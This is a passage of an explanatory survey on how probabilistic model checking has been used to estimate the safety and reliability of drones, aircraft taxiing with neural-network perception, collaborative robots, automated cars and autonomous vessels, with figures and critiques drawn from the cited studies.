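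They took the model's numbers from small simulations. Simulating a whole mission in detail is slow, so they simulated single actions, such as moving into position above an object, and recorded the time and battery charge that each one used. Each action then became one step in the PRISM model. PRISM needs whole numbers for the times, so they rounded each time both up and down and left the choice between the two open. Every result is therefore a range. With three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the results were:

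| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| The drone deposits all the objects in time | 0.679 | 0.761 |
| The drone searches the arena but misses objects | 0.181 | 0.262 |
| The drone makes an emergency landing | 0.055 | 0.063 |

The model had 116 million states. PRISM built it in about eight minutes and checked each property in five to fourteen minutes, while simulating 10,000 missions would have taken more than two weeks. The ranges allow for the rounding but not for errors in the other numbers.

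Fraser and colleagues later published 2,000 full simulations with three objects, in which 87.5 per cent of missions succeeded. Chance could put that figure a percentage point or two from the true rate, but could not explain the gap between it and the PRISM model's maximum of 76.1 per cent. The two set-ups may differ, for example in the time limit, so the comparison is not a fair test of the model. Anyone using the 2016 figures as evidence would still have to explain the gap.

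The simulations also revealed failures that a modeller could easily leave out. Sometimes an object started in the drop zone, where the drone ignores objects, or in a corner that the tracking software did not cover. Other failures came from random faults. A rotor or its motor failed with probability 0.034 per mission, and the gripper failed while carrying an object with probability 0.011. Fraser and colleagues used these figures in their first PRISM model. But the simulator generates the faults itself, so the figures reflect its built-in fault rates, not failures counted on real drones.

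After checking a controller, Giaquinta and colleagues turned to synthesising one. Besides the policies for recharging and searching, they synthesised policies that could switch the sensors to low power or send out two drones. On a four-by-four grid with one object, the shortest expected mission time was 24.0 units for a single drone, 20.5 if it could save time and energy by using low power over squares it had already searched, and 17.5 with two drones. The calculations soon became very large. For two drones on a five-by-four grid, with the option of leaving one at base, the model had 691 million states and PRISM took about four hours.

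Fraser and colleagues tested synthesised policies by putting them back into the controller of the detailed simulation. The simulation represents a real laboratory at Glasgow, which has a flight space of 4 by 7 by 3 metres and a motion-capture system, but the test flights were simulated. The group presents its work as research on designing controllers and does not describe submitting any of it to an authority.

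### How a table can stand in for a neural network

The 2016 drone model represents the camera by a single number, the probability of finding an object in a given place. A camera used to steer an aircraft needs a fuller description, because different mistakes have different effects. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) show how to build one for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller steers according to these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

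A complete model of this loop would have to include every image the camera could take and all 24 layers of the network. The researchers replaced both with a pair of tables. They divided the aircraft's position into five classes (the centre and two on each side) and its heading into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answers, and counted how often it gave each answer. Engineers call such a table a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

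| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages become probabilities in a Markov chain. At each step, the model draws a reading of the position and the heading from the rows for the aircraft's true state. The controller then steers straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to its next state. The size of the model depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network. PRISM could check 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

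An industrial partner specified two properties. The first is the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway by moving more than 8 metres from the centre line. The second is the probability that it turns more than 35 degrees from the line, which would make it hard to manoeuvre.

The paper shows its results as charts, but it also prints the PRISM code, from which anyone can recalculate them. For an aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight, the code gives these probabilities for the first three steps:

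| Event | TaxiNet alone | With a runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| The aircraft turns too far | 1.7% | 0.76% |

Almost all of the 0.91 per cent comes from one sequence of mistakes. First, the controller turns right, usually because TaxiNet has read a straight heading as left (probability 0.266). The aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading further right. It should turn left, but another misreading sends it straight on (0.199). The same happens again (0.172), and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.0091. The mirror-image sequence on the left is about 160 times less likely, mainly because TaxiNet recognises a left heading much more reliably than a right one. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain this difference, and that developers could use such findings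 to choose more training images.

These probabilities are much too high for an aircraft in service, and they rise with every step. If the model ran forever, the aircraft would be certain to leave the taxiway or turn too far. Each result therefore needs a time limit, but the paper does not give the length of a step in seconds or metres.

The runtime monitor checks the network's internal activity as it processes each image. The researchers used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of activity that accompany errors of more than one metre or five degrees. When an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system goes into a safe state. The monitor rejected 18 per cent of the 11,108 images. Among the rest, the share of correct headings rose from 70 to 76 per cent, and the share of correct positions from 62 to 66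 per cent.

These modest gains more than halved the chance of leaving the taxiway, because the monitor made all three mistakes in the dangerous sequence less likely. However, when the aircraft was slightly to the right of the line, the share of correct readings fell from 65.8 to 62.8 per cent with the monitor.

The researchers, one of whom works at Boeing, did not move any aircraft during the analysis and left validation through hardware simulations to future work. They suggest that regulators could examine probabilities of this kind, but do not report that any regulator has done so.

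### Are the errors independent?

Multiplying 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172 is correct only if each misreading is independent of the one before. In the model, the chance of a misreading depends on the aircraft's position, not on whether TaxiNet has just made a mistake. On a real taxiway, consecutive images show nearly the same scene in the same light, so the cause of one error will often still be present in the next image.

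Later data on TaxiNet show that light has a large effect on its accuracy. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) prints parts of separate confusion matrices for bright and dark conditions. In these parts, TaxiNet reads a centred, straight aircraft as heading left about 4 per cent of the time in bright light and 54 per cent in the dark.

If half of all journeys take place in each kind of light, the average error rate is 29 per cent, close to the 30 per cent in the 2023 table. If errors were independent, an aircraft that stayed straight and centred would have a 2.4 per cent chance of three such misreadings in a row (0.29³). But the light is the same at all three steps, so the chance is the average of 0.04³ and 0.54³, or about 8 per cent, more than three times the estimate that assumes independence.

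The effect on the dangerous sequence could be larger. If the conditions that cause its third mistake always cause the second one too, the probability is 0.266 × 0.172, or 4.6 per cent instead of 0.91 per cent. Dependence could also lower the probability, if the conditions that cause one mistake prevent the other. The confusion matrices cannot show which is true, because they count single images rather than sequences and would be the same either way.

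The model makes the same assumption about the monitor's retries. It gives each new image a 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if the sun is low or the lens is dirty, the tenth image will probably look much like the first. The aircraft would then stop on the taxiway far more often than the model predicts, which may be safe but would make the system impractical.

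Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their analysis requires the images to be independent samples from conditions that do not change over time, and they describe relaxing this requirement as challenging but important. They also treat position and heading errors as independent, and note that a joint table would be more precise. Their confidence intervals cover the uncertainty from having a limited number of images, but also assume that the samples are independent.

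One partial remedy is to add lighting to the model's state and use a different confusion matrix for each lighting condition. This deals with causes that the modeller knows about and has enough images to measure. To measure the remaining dependence, engineers would need recordings of whole journeys, with the true position and heading for every frame, to count how often one misreading follows another.

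## How has it been used for robots that work near people?

Robots in laboratories, factories and offices are easier to test than aircraft, so researchers can more often compare a calculated probability with how a real machine behaves. Researchers have modelled a robot's handovers in PRISM and then had volunteers take objects from the robot. Others have generated safety controllers for robots that share a workspace with an operator. Robots that plan their routes with MDPs have worked for weeks at a time in offices and a care home.

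### Handing an object to a person

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) studied BERT 2, a robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory with a humanoid upper body. The robot helps a person assemble a table by handing over parts such as a table leg. It picks up the part, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person then looks at the part, takes hold of it and pulls gently. The robot should let go only if its sensors confirm all three actions.

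The researchers drew on ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, and on two related standards for personal care robots and collaborative robots. Their first requirement was a minimum success rate of 95 per cent for a hypothetical factory and 60 per cent for a research laboratory. Other requirements dealt more directly with safety. For example, the robot must not let go if the person is not ready, and its hand must move at less than 250 millimetres per second within 10 centimetres of the person.

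They first wrote a PRISM model of the person, the robot, the three sensors and a clock. They had no data on the sensors, so they assumed each was right 95 per cent of the time. The modelled person always paid attention and did everything correctly. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995 per cent.

A detailed simulation that ran the robot's real control software gave a very different result, with only 80 of 100 handovers succeeding. Most of the failures happened because the robot dropped the object, a possibility the PRISM model did not include. The researchers then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, and it dropped it three times. The simulation had therefore overestimated how often drops happen, but it had revealed a real problem.

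Ten volunteers then each took part in ten handovers with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the object twice. In three cases the motion-tracking system lost the object, and in seven the robot did not register the person's pull, apparently because it was too gentle.

The team adjusted the simulator to match these failures, partly by trial and error, and 87.8 per cent of 500 new simulated handovers succeeded. In one of them the control software crashed because it could not handle a time-out in the motion planner. This had not happened in the trials with volunteers. The team then corrected the PRISM model in four steps:

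| Version of the PRISM model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Original guesses about the sensors | 99.9995% |
| Sensor error rates from the trials | 99.9995% |
| Each sensor gives only one reading per handover | 90.0% |
| The grip fails in 2% of handovers | 88.2% |
| The motion planner fails in 0.2% of handovers | 88.0% |

At first, adding the measured error rates to the model made almost no difference to its results. The model let the robot take new readings until it timed out after 100 seconds and treated each reading as independent of the last, so a later reading corrected almost any error. In the trials, however, the cause of an error could last for the whole attempt, since a person who pulls too gently may keep doing so. The TaxiNet model could be wrong for the same reason, because it also treated successive camera errors as independent. Webster and colleagues had measured how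 often a sensor failed per handover, so they changed their model to use one reading per handover.

The final agreement between the three methods is weak evidence that the model is accurate. PRISM's answer is now the product of four success rates, 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880, and three of them come from the same 100 handovers that produced the figure of 88 per cent, so the model could hardly have given a different answer. A new set of handovers with new volunteers would have been a real test. With only 100 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 80 to 93 per cent, even if the trials were independent. That range is still narrow enough to conclude that the robot meets the 60 per cent requirement and misses the 95 per cent one.

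The disagreements were more useful because the team investigated them and found that the robot could drop the object, that the software could crash, and that the model applied error rates to the wrong unit. Webster and colleagues call the method "corroborative" because each technique checks the others. They suggest that engineers could rely on the lowest figure if the techniques still disagree after several rounds. This is cautious only if the techniques do not share an error. In the first round, for example, neither the PRISM model nor the simulator included a pull too gentle for the robot to detect.

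There is much less evidence about safety than about success. The PRISM model contains no speeds or distances, so the team could not use it to check the limit on hand speed near a person. The real robot kept to that limit in all 90 trials for which the team had a result. But in 20 of 98 trials, it broke a different speed limit, which applies when it starts. (The paper's text gives 78 violations, but its table shows that 78 is the number of trials that passed.) The team recommended adding a speed limit for when the robot resets, to avoid dangerous collisions.

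### Generating a safety controller for a shared workspace

Many factories keep people away from robots with fences, or stop the robot when somebody comes near. Stopping interrupts the work, so engineers want a controller that responds less drastically when possible. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) describes a method for generating such controllers. Its example is a manufacturing cell at a British company, where an operator works with a robot arm and a spot welder. The existing cell has a range finder and a light barrier that trigger an emergency stop.

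The method starts from a hazard analysis and gives each hazard a small life cycle. One hazard is that the operator is close to the welding spot while the robot and welder are working. Its life cycle in the model is:

1. The hazard is inactive while the operator is elsewhere.
2. It becomes active when the operator approaches the welding spot. The range finder usually detects this, but it misses the operator with probability 0.05.
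3. If the controller knows about the hazard, it stops the robot and the welder and tells the operator to leave. The hazard is then "mitigated".
4. Once the operator has left, the controller lets work resume and the hazard is inactive again.

If the range finder misses the operator or the controller reacts too late, an accident follows with probability 0.2. The largest version of the model has seven such hazards and accidents, each with a life cycle of three phases. That gives 3^7 = 2,187 possible combinations, but the engineers can rule out those that make no sense, which leaves 122. A program called YAP combines the life cycles with a model of the work and produces an MDP for PRISM.

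The controller's options come from ISO/TS 15066, the specification for collaborative robots. It describes four ways to make shared work safer: stopping the robot while a person is in the shared space, letting the person guide it by hand, adjusting its speed to the person's distance, and limiting its force. Engineers can score each response for how much it disrupts the work and annoys the operator. An emergency stop, for example, scores 10 for disruption and 2 for nuisance. Engineers also rank the modes by risk, so that a response to a hazard cannot move the robot into a riskier mode. PRISM then searches for a policy with the best combination of the factors the engineers want to optimise.

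Gleirscher and Calinescu tried three sets of goals. For each policy, they calculated the probability of avoiding an accident, starting from each state in which a hazard was active. The results for the largest model, which has 21,670 states, were:

| What PRISM optimised | Lowest probability of avoiding an accident | Average over the hazardous states |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk and finishing the tasks | 0 | 0.94 |
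| Productivity and finishing the tasks | 0 | 0.72 |
| Effectiveness of the controller and nuisance | 1 | 1 |

The productivity policy does badly on safety because its goals include no penalty for accidents. An engineer who wanted both productivity and safety would have to add a limit on risk, which the method allows.

A probability of 1 in the last row means that accidents never happen, but only under two important conditions. First, Gleirscher and Calinescu start the calculation from states in which the controller has at least sensed the hazard, so it excludes the 5 per cent of approaches that the range finder misses. Second, PRISM chose some of the actions of the operator, robot and welder along with those of the controller, the same problem as with the flight times in the Glasgow drone model. The operator may therefore have behaved conveniently in the safest policy and unusually recklessly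 in the productivity policy. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that each policy is safe only relative to these choices, and that a high probability of avoiding accidents does not prove that the controller is effective. They planned to use games to separate the controller's actions from those of the operator, robot and welder.

They did not run the controller in the real cell or in a replica at the University of Sheffield, which would have required turning the policy into software first. Gleirscher, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022), in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, extended the method to testing the control software, using generated code and a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a particular physical system. Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, came closer to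 a real workplace by synthesising a controller for an ICONSYS iAM-R, a mobile robot that carries out machining alongside an operator in a prototype manufacturing cell.

Testing is necessary even though PRISM has checked the policy. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, point out that the policy passes through several tools and notations before it becomes working software, and each translation could introduce an error. Standards for safety-critical systems also generally require tests before an authority gives credit towards approval. But testing the software against its policy cannot show that 5 per cent is the right figure for the range finder. Gleirscher and Peleska say that the risk guarantee depends on conservative assumptions about probabilities.

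The machinery standards supply the list of safe modes and some of the requirements, and a controller that uses those modes is easier to explain to an assessor. However, including a mode in the model or getting a favourable result from PRISM does not show that the finished cell conforms to the standard. Gleirscher and Calinescu claim only that their results can be used as evidence in an assurance case.

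### Weeks of work in an office and a care home

The robots in STRANDS, a European research programme, spent far more time among people. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge et al., 2016) describes four deployments in 2014 and 2015. In the security deployments, a robot patrolled offices for the company G4S and checked for problems such as open fire exits. In the others, a robot guided visitors, displayed information and assisted with walking therapy at a Vienna care home for older people. In total, the robots operated for 104 days, travelled 116 kilometres and completed 8,444 tasks. The longest run lasted 28 days.

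Each robot had a map of useful places, such as desks and doorways, and the routes between them. Whenever it tried a route, it recorded whether it arrived and how long it took. The software used these records to estimate each route's probability of success and travel time at different times, and put the estimates into an MDP. It then calculated a policy for reaching the next destination that favoured quick and reliable routes. For example, if the way past a reception desk was often blocked in the morning, the robot could learn to go round.

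Hawes and colleagues base the planner on a 2014 method by Lacerda, Parker and Hawes that finds policies for tasks written in temporal logic, though they do not call their approach probabilistic model checking. The robots planned this way repeatedly as they worked, whereas most of the other studies ran the model checker once, offline. The article gives no figure for how much the learned probabilities reduced failures.

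These calculations estimate how likely the robot is to arrive and how soon. Arrival matters somewhat for safety, because a stranded robot could block a corridor, but the MDP has no state for hurting someone. It counts a route as failed without distinguishing whether the obstacle was a chair or a person. Other parts of the robot protected against collisions, such as obstacle avoidance, zones it could not enter, and a bumper that cut off the drive when pressed.

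The failure records show why this distinction matters. In the 2015 deployments, the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation failures, and 900 succeeded. Of these attempts, 325 followed a pressed bumper, after which the robot had to ask someone nearby to push it clear, often more than once. For the planner, these events are reasons to try another route. A safety assessor would want to know what the bumper had touched, how fast the robot was moving and whether anybody was hurt, but the published figures include none of this.

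The planner's probabilities are therefore evidence of reliability. The deployments are somewhat better evidence of safety, but 104 days is a short time in which to observe rare accidents. Even if nobody was hurt, the deployments would show with 95 per cent confidence only that injuries happen less often than about once every 35 days of operation. For the planner to provide safety evidence, its designers would have to add harmful contact to the model and estimate its probability on each route.

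### How much do the results depend on human behaviour?

These models represent people much more simply than they represent robots. The handover model explicitly assumes that the person always pays attention. Gleirscher and Calinescu assumed that the operator enters the cell with probability 0.1 while knowing that the robot and welder are active. They could not collect data from the company, and they describe their probabilities as best guesses. The probabilities for the people who approach the light-treatment robot in strawberry fields are also assumed.

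Some conclusions hold whatever people do. The real handovers failed the 95 per cent requirement even with attentive volunteers, and less attentive people would only lower the success rate. At a success rate of 88 per cent for attentive people, less attentive people could abandon almost a third of handovers before the overall rate fell below the 60 per cent requirement.

Eight of the ten volunteers worked or studied in robotics, so they were not typical factory workers, and all of them practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. Even so, four people had no failures while one failed in four of ten attempts. Webster and colleagues found no significant effect of experience with robots, though a group of ten is too small to rule one out. In the model, the seven missed pulls count as pressure sensor errors, but they depended just as much on how people pulled. If users with weaker hands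 doubled this error rate, the calculated success rate would fall from 88 to 81 per cent.

The estimated risk to the operator in the welding cell is more sensitive to errors in the guessed probabilities. Ignoring the timing of events, the chance that the operator enters, the range finder misses them and an accident follows is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001. If all three guesses are too low by a factor of two, the risk is eight times as high. The operator's behaviour may also depend on the controller, since people annoyed by frequent stops might start to ignore the warnings or look for ways round the sensors. The model includes a score for nuisance but fixes the chance of entering at 10 per cent, so an annoying controller does not make the modelled operator less careful.

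A worst-case calculation would avoid these guesses about behaviour, but an operator who could enter the cell without limit would eventually have an accident under almost any controller. Gleirscher and Calinescu note that workplace safety normally assumes trained staff who make realistic mistakes and do not act maliciously. A modeller could therefore limit how often the operator can make a mistake. With at most one unsafe entry per shift, the other two guesses would give a risk of at most 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent per shift, no matter when the operator entered. The employer could then count entries to check whether the limit was realistic.

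Records of what people do around a robot could show how often they come within its reach. During the 2015 security deployment, the STRANDS robot recorded 42,850 paths that people walked through the office. The care home robot learned when and where people were likely to use its screen. Hawes and colleagues used these data to spot unusual movements and to plan the robot's schedule.

Ordinary records may still lack the behaviour that matters most. In the handover trials, every volunteer was ready every time, so nobody could observe whether the robot would let go too early. Webster and colleagues nevertheless assumed there was zero probability that a sensor would wrongly report a person as ready. PRISM then calculated a probability of 1 that the robot never hands an object to someone who is not ready, which was almost inevitable with these inputs. The simulation found no violations either, but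 its check counted a person as ready whenever the sensors reported that they were.

The team's original guess of a 5 per cent error rate would have made this requirement much harder to meet. Suppose the errors are independent and the robot takes ten readings. If a person holds and pulls the object but looks away, only the gaze sensor has to be wrong, and the robot lets go too early about 40 per cent of the time. If the person is not looking, holding or pulling, all three sensors have to be wrong at once, and the robot lets go too early only about 0.1 per cent of the time. To find out which figure is closer to the real rate, researchers would have to ask volunteers to get the handover wrong on purpose, preferably with a soft object.

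## How has it been used for road vehicles, vessels and spacecraft?

An automated car can become dangerous because a part breaks, or because its software makes a bad decision while every part works. Engineers have better-established methods for calculating the risk from broken parts. Manufacturers usually supply failure models for their hardware, and the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, already includes analyzing such failures. To calculate the risk of a bad decision, engineers also have to model cameras, drivers and traffic.

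### Hardware failures in automated cars

Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, extended a study they had first presented in 2017. Two of the five authors worked at BMW and the others at RWTH Aachen University. A vehicle guidance system perceives the surroundings, plans a path and controls the engine and brakes. The driver may not be watching, so the system has to keep operating safely for a while, for example ten seconds, after a part fails. The study compares three ways to achieve this:

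- Three equal paths each do all the perception and planning, and a voter rejects any single path that disagrees with the other two.
- A nominal path provides the full function, including comfort features. A simpler safety path runs alongside it and takes over if the nominal trajectory is unsafe.
- A main path detects its own hardware failures. A switch then starts a fallback path, which is off until the car needs it.

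After a takeover in either of the last two designs, the car is "degraded", meaning it still drives safely but with reduced functions. Each design can run on different arrangements of computers, and the study analyses eight combinations.

A fault tree breaks a failure of the whole system down into combinations of smaller failures. An ordinary fault tree records only which parts have failed, but these designs also depend on order and time, which dynamic fault trees have extra symbols to represent. If the switch in the third design breaks before the main path does, the car can't change to the fallback path, but if it breaks after the change, there is no effect. In the model, the fallback path also cannot fail while it is off. Suppose each path fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the car runs for 10,000 hours. The probability that both paths fail is 0.9 per cent if both run throughout, but 0.5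 per cent if the second starts only when the first fails.

The model checker Storm translates the tree into a continuous-time Markov chain. Each state records which parts have failed and, where it matters, in what order, and each move adds one fault. Each move has a rate, such as 10⁻⁷ per hour, and can happen at any time, whereas the Markov chains in earlier sections moved in steps. A part with a constant failure rate λ has failed by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt).

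The largest tree had 305 elements, including 114 basic faults. In principle, these faults can combine in 2^114 (about 2 × 10^34) ways, even ignoring their order. Storm reduced this to 5,179,105 states by simplifying the tree and exploiting symmetries, for example between sensors. It can also explore only part of the model and calculate two bounds, one assuming that every unexplored state is a system failure and the other assuming that none leads to a failure. For the largest model, this method needed 206,410 states and 12 seconds to produce a result within 1 per cent.

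The table gives results for five of the eight combinations over a working life of 10,000 hours.

| Design | States | Fails | Fails or becomes degraded | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal paths on three computers | 5,377 | 1.6% | Not applicable | 86,000 hours |
| Nominal and safety paths on three computers | 5,953 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 340,000 hours |
| Nominal and safety paths on two computers | 1,153 | 1.2% | 5.2% | 110,000 hours |
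| Main and fallback paths on two computers | 385 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 310,000 hours |
| Nominal and safety paths on one computer | 193 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 69,000 hours |

Putting both paths on one computer removes the benefit of having two. The second and fourth designs fail about equally often, but the fourth is much less likely to lose some of its functions, which matters to customers.

The third design uses a computer with extra checks. These checks miss 0.1 per cent of faults, compared with 1 per cent for the usual safety mechanism at the highest safety level, but the additional hardware makes faults ten times as frequent, so the rate of missed faults is the same. Ghadhab and colleagues found only a marginal benefit.

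In the second and fourth designs, almost all of the 1.0 per cent comes from failures without an earlier degraded state, so requiring the driver to stop within an hour of losing a function would hardly reduce the total. The risk also grows with age, because the car gradually uses up its spare parts. A constant probability of 1 per cent per 10,000 hours would give a mean time to failure of about a million hours, but the calculated means are around a third of that.

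### Failure rates and automotive safety integrity levels

ISO 26262 classifies hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The lowest class, QM, requires no special safety measures, and the others run from ASIL A to the most demanding, ASIL D. Engineers choose the level by considering the driving situation, the possible harm and how well the driver could control the car after the malfunction. The level determines how reliable the hardware has to be. Following an unsafe trajectory is an ASIL D hazard, for which Ghadhab and colleagues give a limit of 10⁻⁸ residual hardware failures per hour. If a million cars each drove for 300 hours a year, that limit would allow about three such failures a year in total.

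Dividing a design's probability of failure by its working life gives an hourly rate that can be compared with this limit. A 1.0 per cent chance over 10,000 hours is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about 300 failures a year in the same fleet. All eight combinations have rates 100 to 600 times the limit. Better computers could not bring them within it, because the designs in the table need all four of their actuators, the parts that operate the brakes and other controls. Each actuator fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the four together contribute about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 40 times the limit even if no computer fails.

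Ghadhab and colleagues chose the failure rates for illustration and warn readers not to draw conclusions about BMW's designs from them. The study is evidence that the method can compare realistic designs quickly, but even its ranking of the designs depends on the assumed rates. For example, better fault detection made little difference in the main-and-fallback design but had a larger effect in the two-computer version of the nominal-and-safety design.

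The method's Markov chain includes all the combinations of failures in the fault tree, which is a clear advantage over common practice. Most analyses under ISO 26262 cover failures of only one or two parts, but the standard requires engineers to look at larger combinations when a design relies on redundant safety mechanisms.

Ghadhab and colleagues assume that functions such as perception have no systematic faults, so their calculated failure rate does not include bad decisions. If the perception software fails to detect a cyclist while all the hardware works, the system still counts as healthy in the model. Three copies of the same software would probably miss the same cyclist, and the voter would accept their unanimous answer. In a safety case, the failure rate could therefore support a claim about the computers, sensors and actuators, but the claim that the car chooses safe trajectories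 would need other evidence.

### Satellites and spacecraft

Spacecraft studies have used probabilistic model checking mainly for hardware. In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues list one study of the reliability, availability and maintainability of satellite systems and another of the reliability of spacecraft designs. Reliability and availability can differ greatly for the same equipment. Suppose a satellite's transmitter fails once every 10,000 hours on average, and ground staff need ten hours to restore it. Its availability is 99.9 per cent, but its reliability over a year, meaning the probability that it runs that long without failing, is only 42 per cent. Availability matters most to an operator who can resend lost data, but a spacecraft that needs its transmitter during a single landing depends on reliability.

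According to the survey, such calculations can require a lot of computation when the probabilities are very low or the system has many components. They also cover only hardware, such as transmitters and thrusters, and don't show whether the onboard software would choose a safe manoeuvre.

### Keeping a driver ready to take over

A car with conditional automation (Level 3) drives itself in limited conditions and asks the person in the driver's seat to take over when it reaches the limits of those conditions. In June 2020, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation for one such system, which keeps the car in its lane at up to 60 kilometres per hour. If the driver does not respond to a request, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane. Stopping on a motorway is a last resort, but drivers may miss the request because people find it very hard to stay attentive while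 a machine drives.

*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) proposed a system that alerts drivers before their attention drops too far. A neural network uses eye movements, heart rate, sweating and data from the car to predict how the driver would respond to a request. In earlier tests, its accuracy was 96 per cent for whether the driver would respond, 93 per cent for how soon, and 83 per cent for how well. The system uses these predictions to rate the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and a controller decides which alerts to give and whether to slow the car down.

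Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, built the network's mistakes into the model. They used a network that gives the three ratings directly, kept 25 per cent of the driver data for testing it, and turned its error table into probabilities, as the TaxiNet study did for a camera. They also added two checks that run alongside the network while it operates. One tests whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8, and the other tests whether a small change in the input could change its prediction. The controller can then react differently to predictions that pass and predictions that fail.

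The paper prints the counts for its other example, a mobile robot that predicts whether it is on a collision course. With the confidence check, they work out as follows:

| True situation | Right, passes check | Wrong, passes check | Right, fails check | Wrong, fails check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 41% | 3% | 50% | 6% |
| Not on a collision course | 58% | 3% | 20% | 19% |

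When the path is clear, the network is right 95 per cent of the time if its prediction passes the check, but only half the time if the prediction fails. A controller could act on predictions that pass and have the robot wait and look again after those that fail.

In the car model, each state contains the driver's true condition as well as the network's rating, but the controller may use only the rating, the results of the checks and the current alerts. Calinescu and colleagues found that tools for such problems, known as partially observable Markov decision processes, could not handle their combination of requirements. Instead, they wrote a Markov chain with adjustable settings, one for each reading the controller might receive, and searched for good values. The three alerts (visual, acoustic and haptic) can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations for each reading. With both checks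 there are twelve possible readings, so the search covers at least 8^12, or about 69 billion, controllers.

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, generated the candidate controllers. PRISM calculated each candidate's expected risk and nuisance over a 45-minute trip, with limits of 100 points for risk and 6,000 for nuisance. The search took five hours on five processors. It may have missed the best controllers, but every controller that PRISM accepted meets the limits in the model. Using at least one check gave better compromises between risk and nuisance than using none, and adding the second helped only slightly. When the team designed controllers as if the network were always right, the predicted risk and nuisance differed from the values in the model that included the network's errors.

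The risk figure is an expected score, so nobody can convert it into a probability of crashing. The evidence from drivers is also limited. Volunteers in an earlier driving-simulator study supplied the data for training and testing the network, but the 2024 paper evaluates the alert controllers only in the model. The paper therefore assumes how quickly an alert restores a driver's attention, and in 2021 Calinescu and colleagues had described such timings as much harder to determine than the controller's own. An alert could also change a driver's pulse and sweating, which would affect the network's accuracy. The training and test data came from the same study, so the test data are weak evidence about other drivers or real traffic. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the controllers may break their limits if the test data are not representative.

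In the 2021 paper, the team considered the network accurate enough because the car can always fall back on a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Under that design, the alerts mainly reduce the number of sudden stops. The car's safety depends on whether it can always stop safely, which the attention model doesn't test.

### An underwater vehicle that collects data

Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic planning for AUV data harvesting from smart underwater sensor networks*, used Markov decision processes to plan the route of an autonomous underwater vehicle that collects data from underwater sensors. Such vehicles usually choose their route with hand-written rules. Budd's team instead gave the planner a probability distribution for how much valuable data each sensor holds. When a sensor reports its contents during the mission, the vehicle can change its plan according to the time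 left.

An invented example shows why waiting for this information can help. A vehicle has time to visit only one of two sensors. Sensor A certainly holds data worth 5 points, while sensor B is equally likely to hold nothing or data worth 8 points. If the vehicle has to decide in advance, it should choose A and collect 5 points. If it can first find out what B holds, it collects 8 points half the time and 5 points otherwise, an average of 6.5.

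Budd and colleagues tested their planner in simulation and in a real-world field trial, which sets their work apart from the ship and driver studies in this section. The planner maximises the expected value of the data collected within a time limit, so a successful trial is evidence that the method can run a useful mission with real equipment, but it gives little information about how often the vehicle would hit something or fail to return.

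### A ship outside its design conditions

An autonomous system's operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions, specified by its designers, in which it should work safely. A system at sea may still meet conditions outside that range, such as vessels that move faster than the designers expected. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) propose SAVE, a method for adapting the controller when this happens. They presented it in April 2026 using the example of an autonomous ship among two types of crewed vessels.

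The method first divides the ship's surroundings into situations. The paper's illustration uses the number of nearby vessels of each type (none, low or high) and the time to a possible collision (short or long), which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. A Markov chain contains the probabilities of moving from one situation to another or to a failure. During a voyage, the system updates these probabilities from what it observes, and PRISM checks two requirements:

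- The probability of having too little time to avoid a collision, at some point in the next 50 situations, must be below 0.99.
- The probability of a near-catastrophic collision in the same period must be below 0.95.

If either requirement fails, SAVE finds the situation that misses its limit by the most and blocks every move out of it in the model. In practice, the ship would make an emergency stop on reaching that situation. SAVE then repeats the calculation and blocks further situations if necessary, up to four in these tests.

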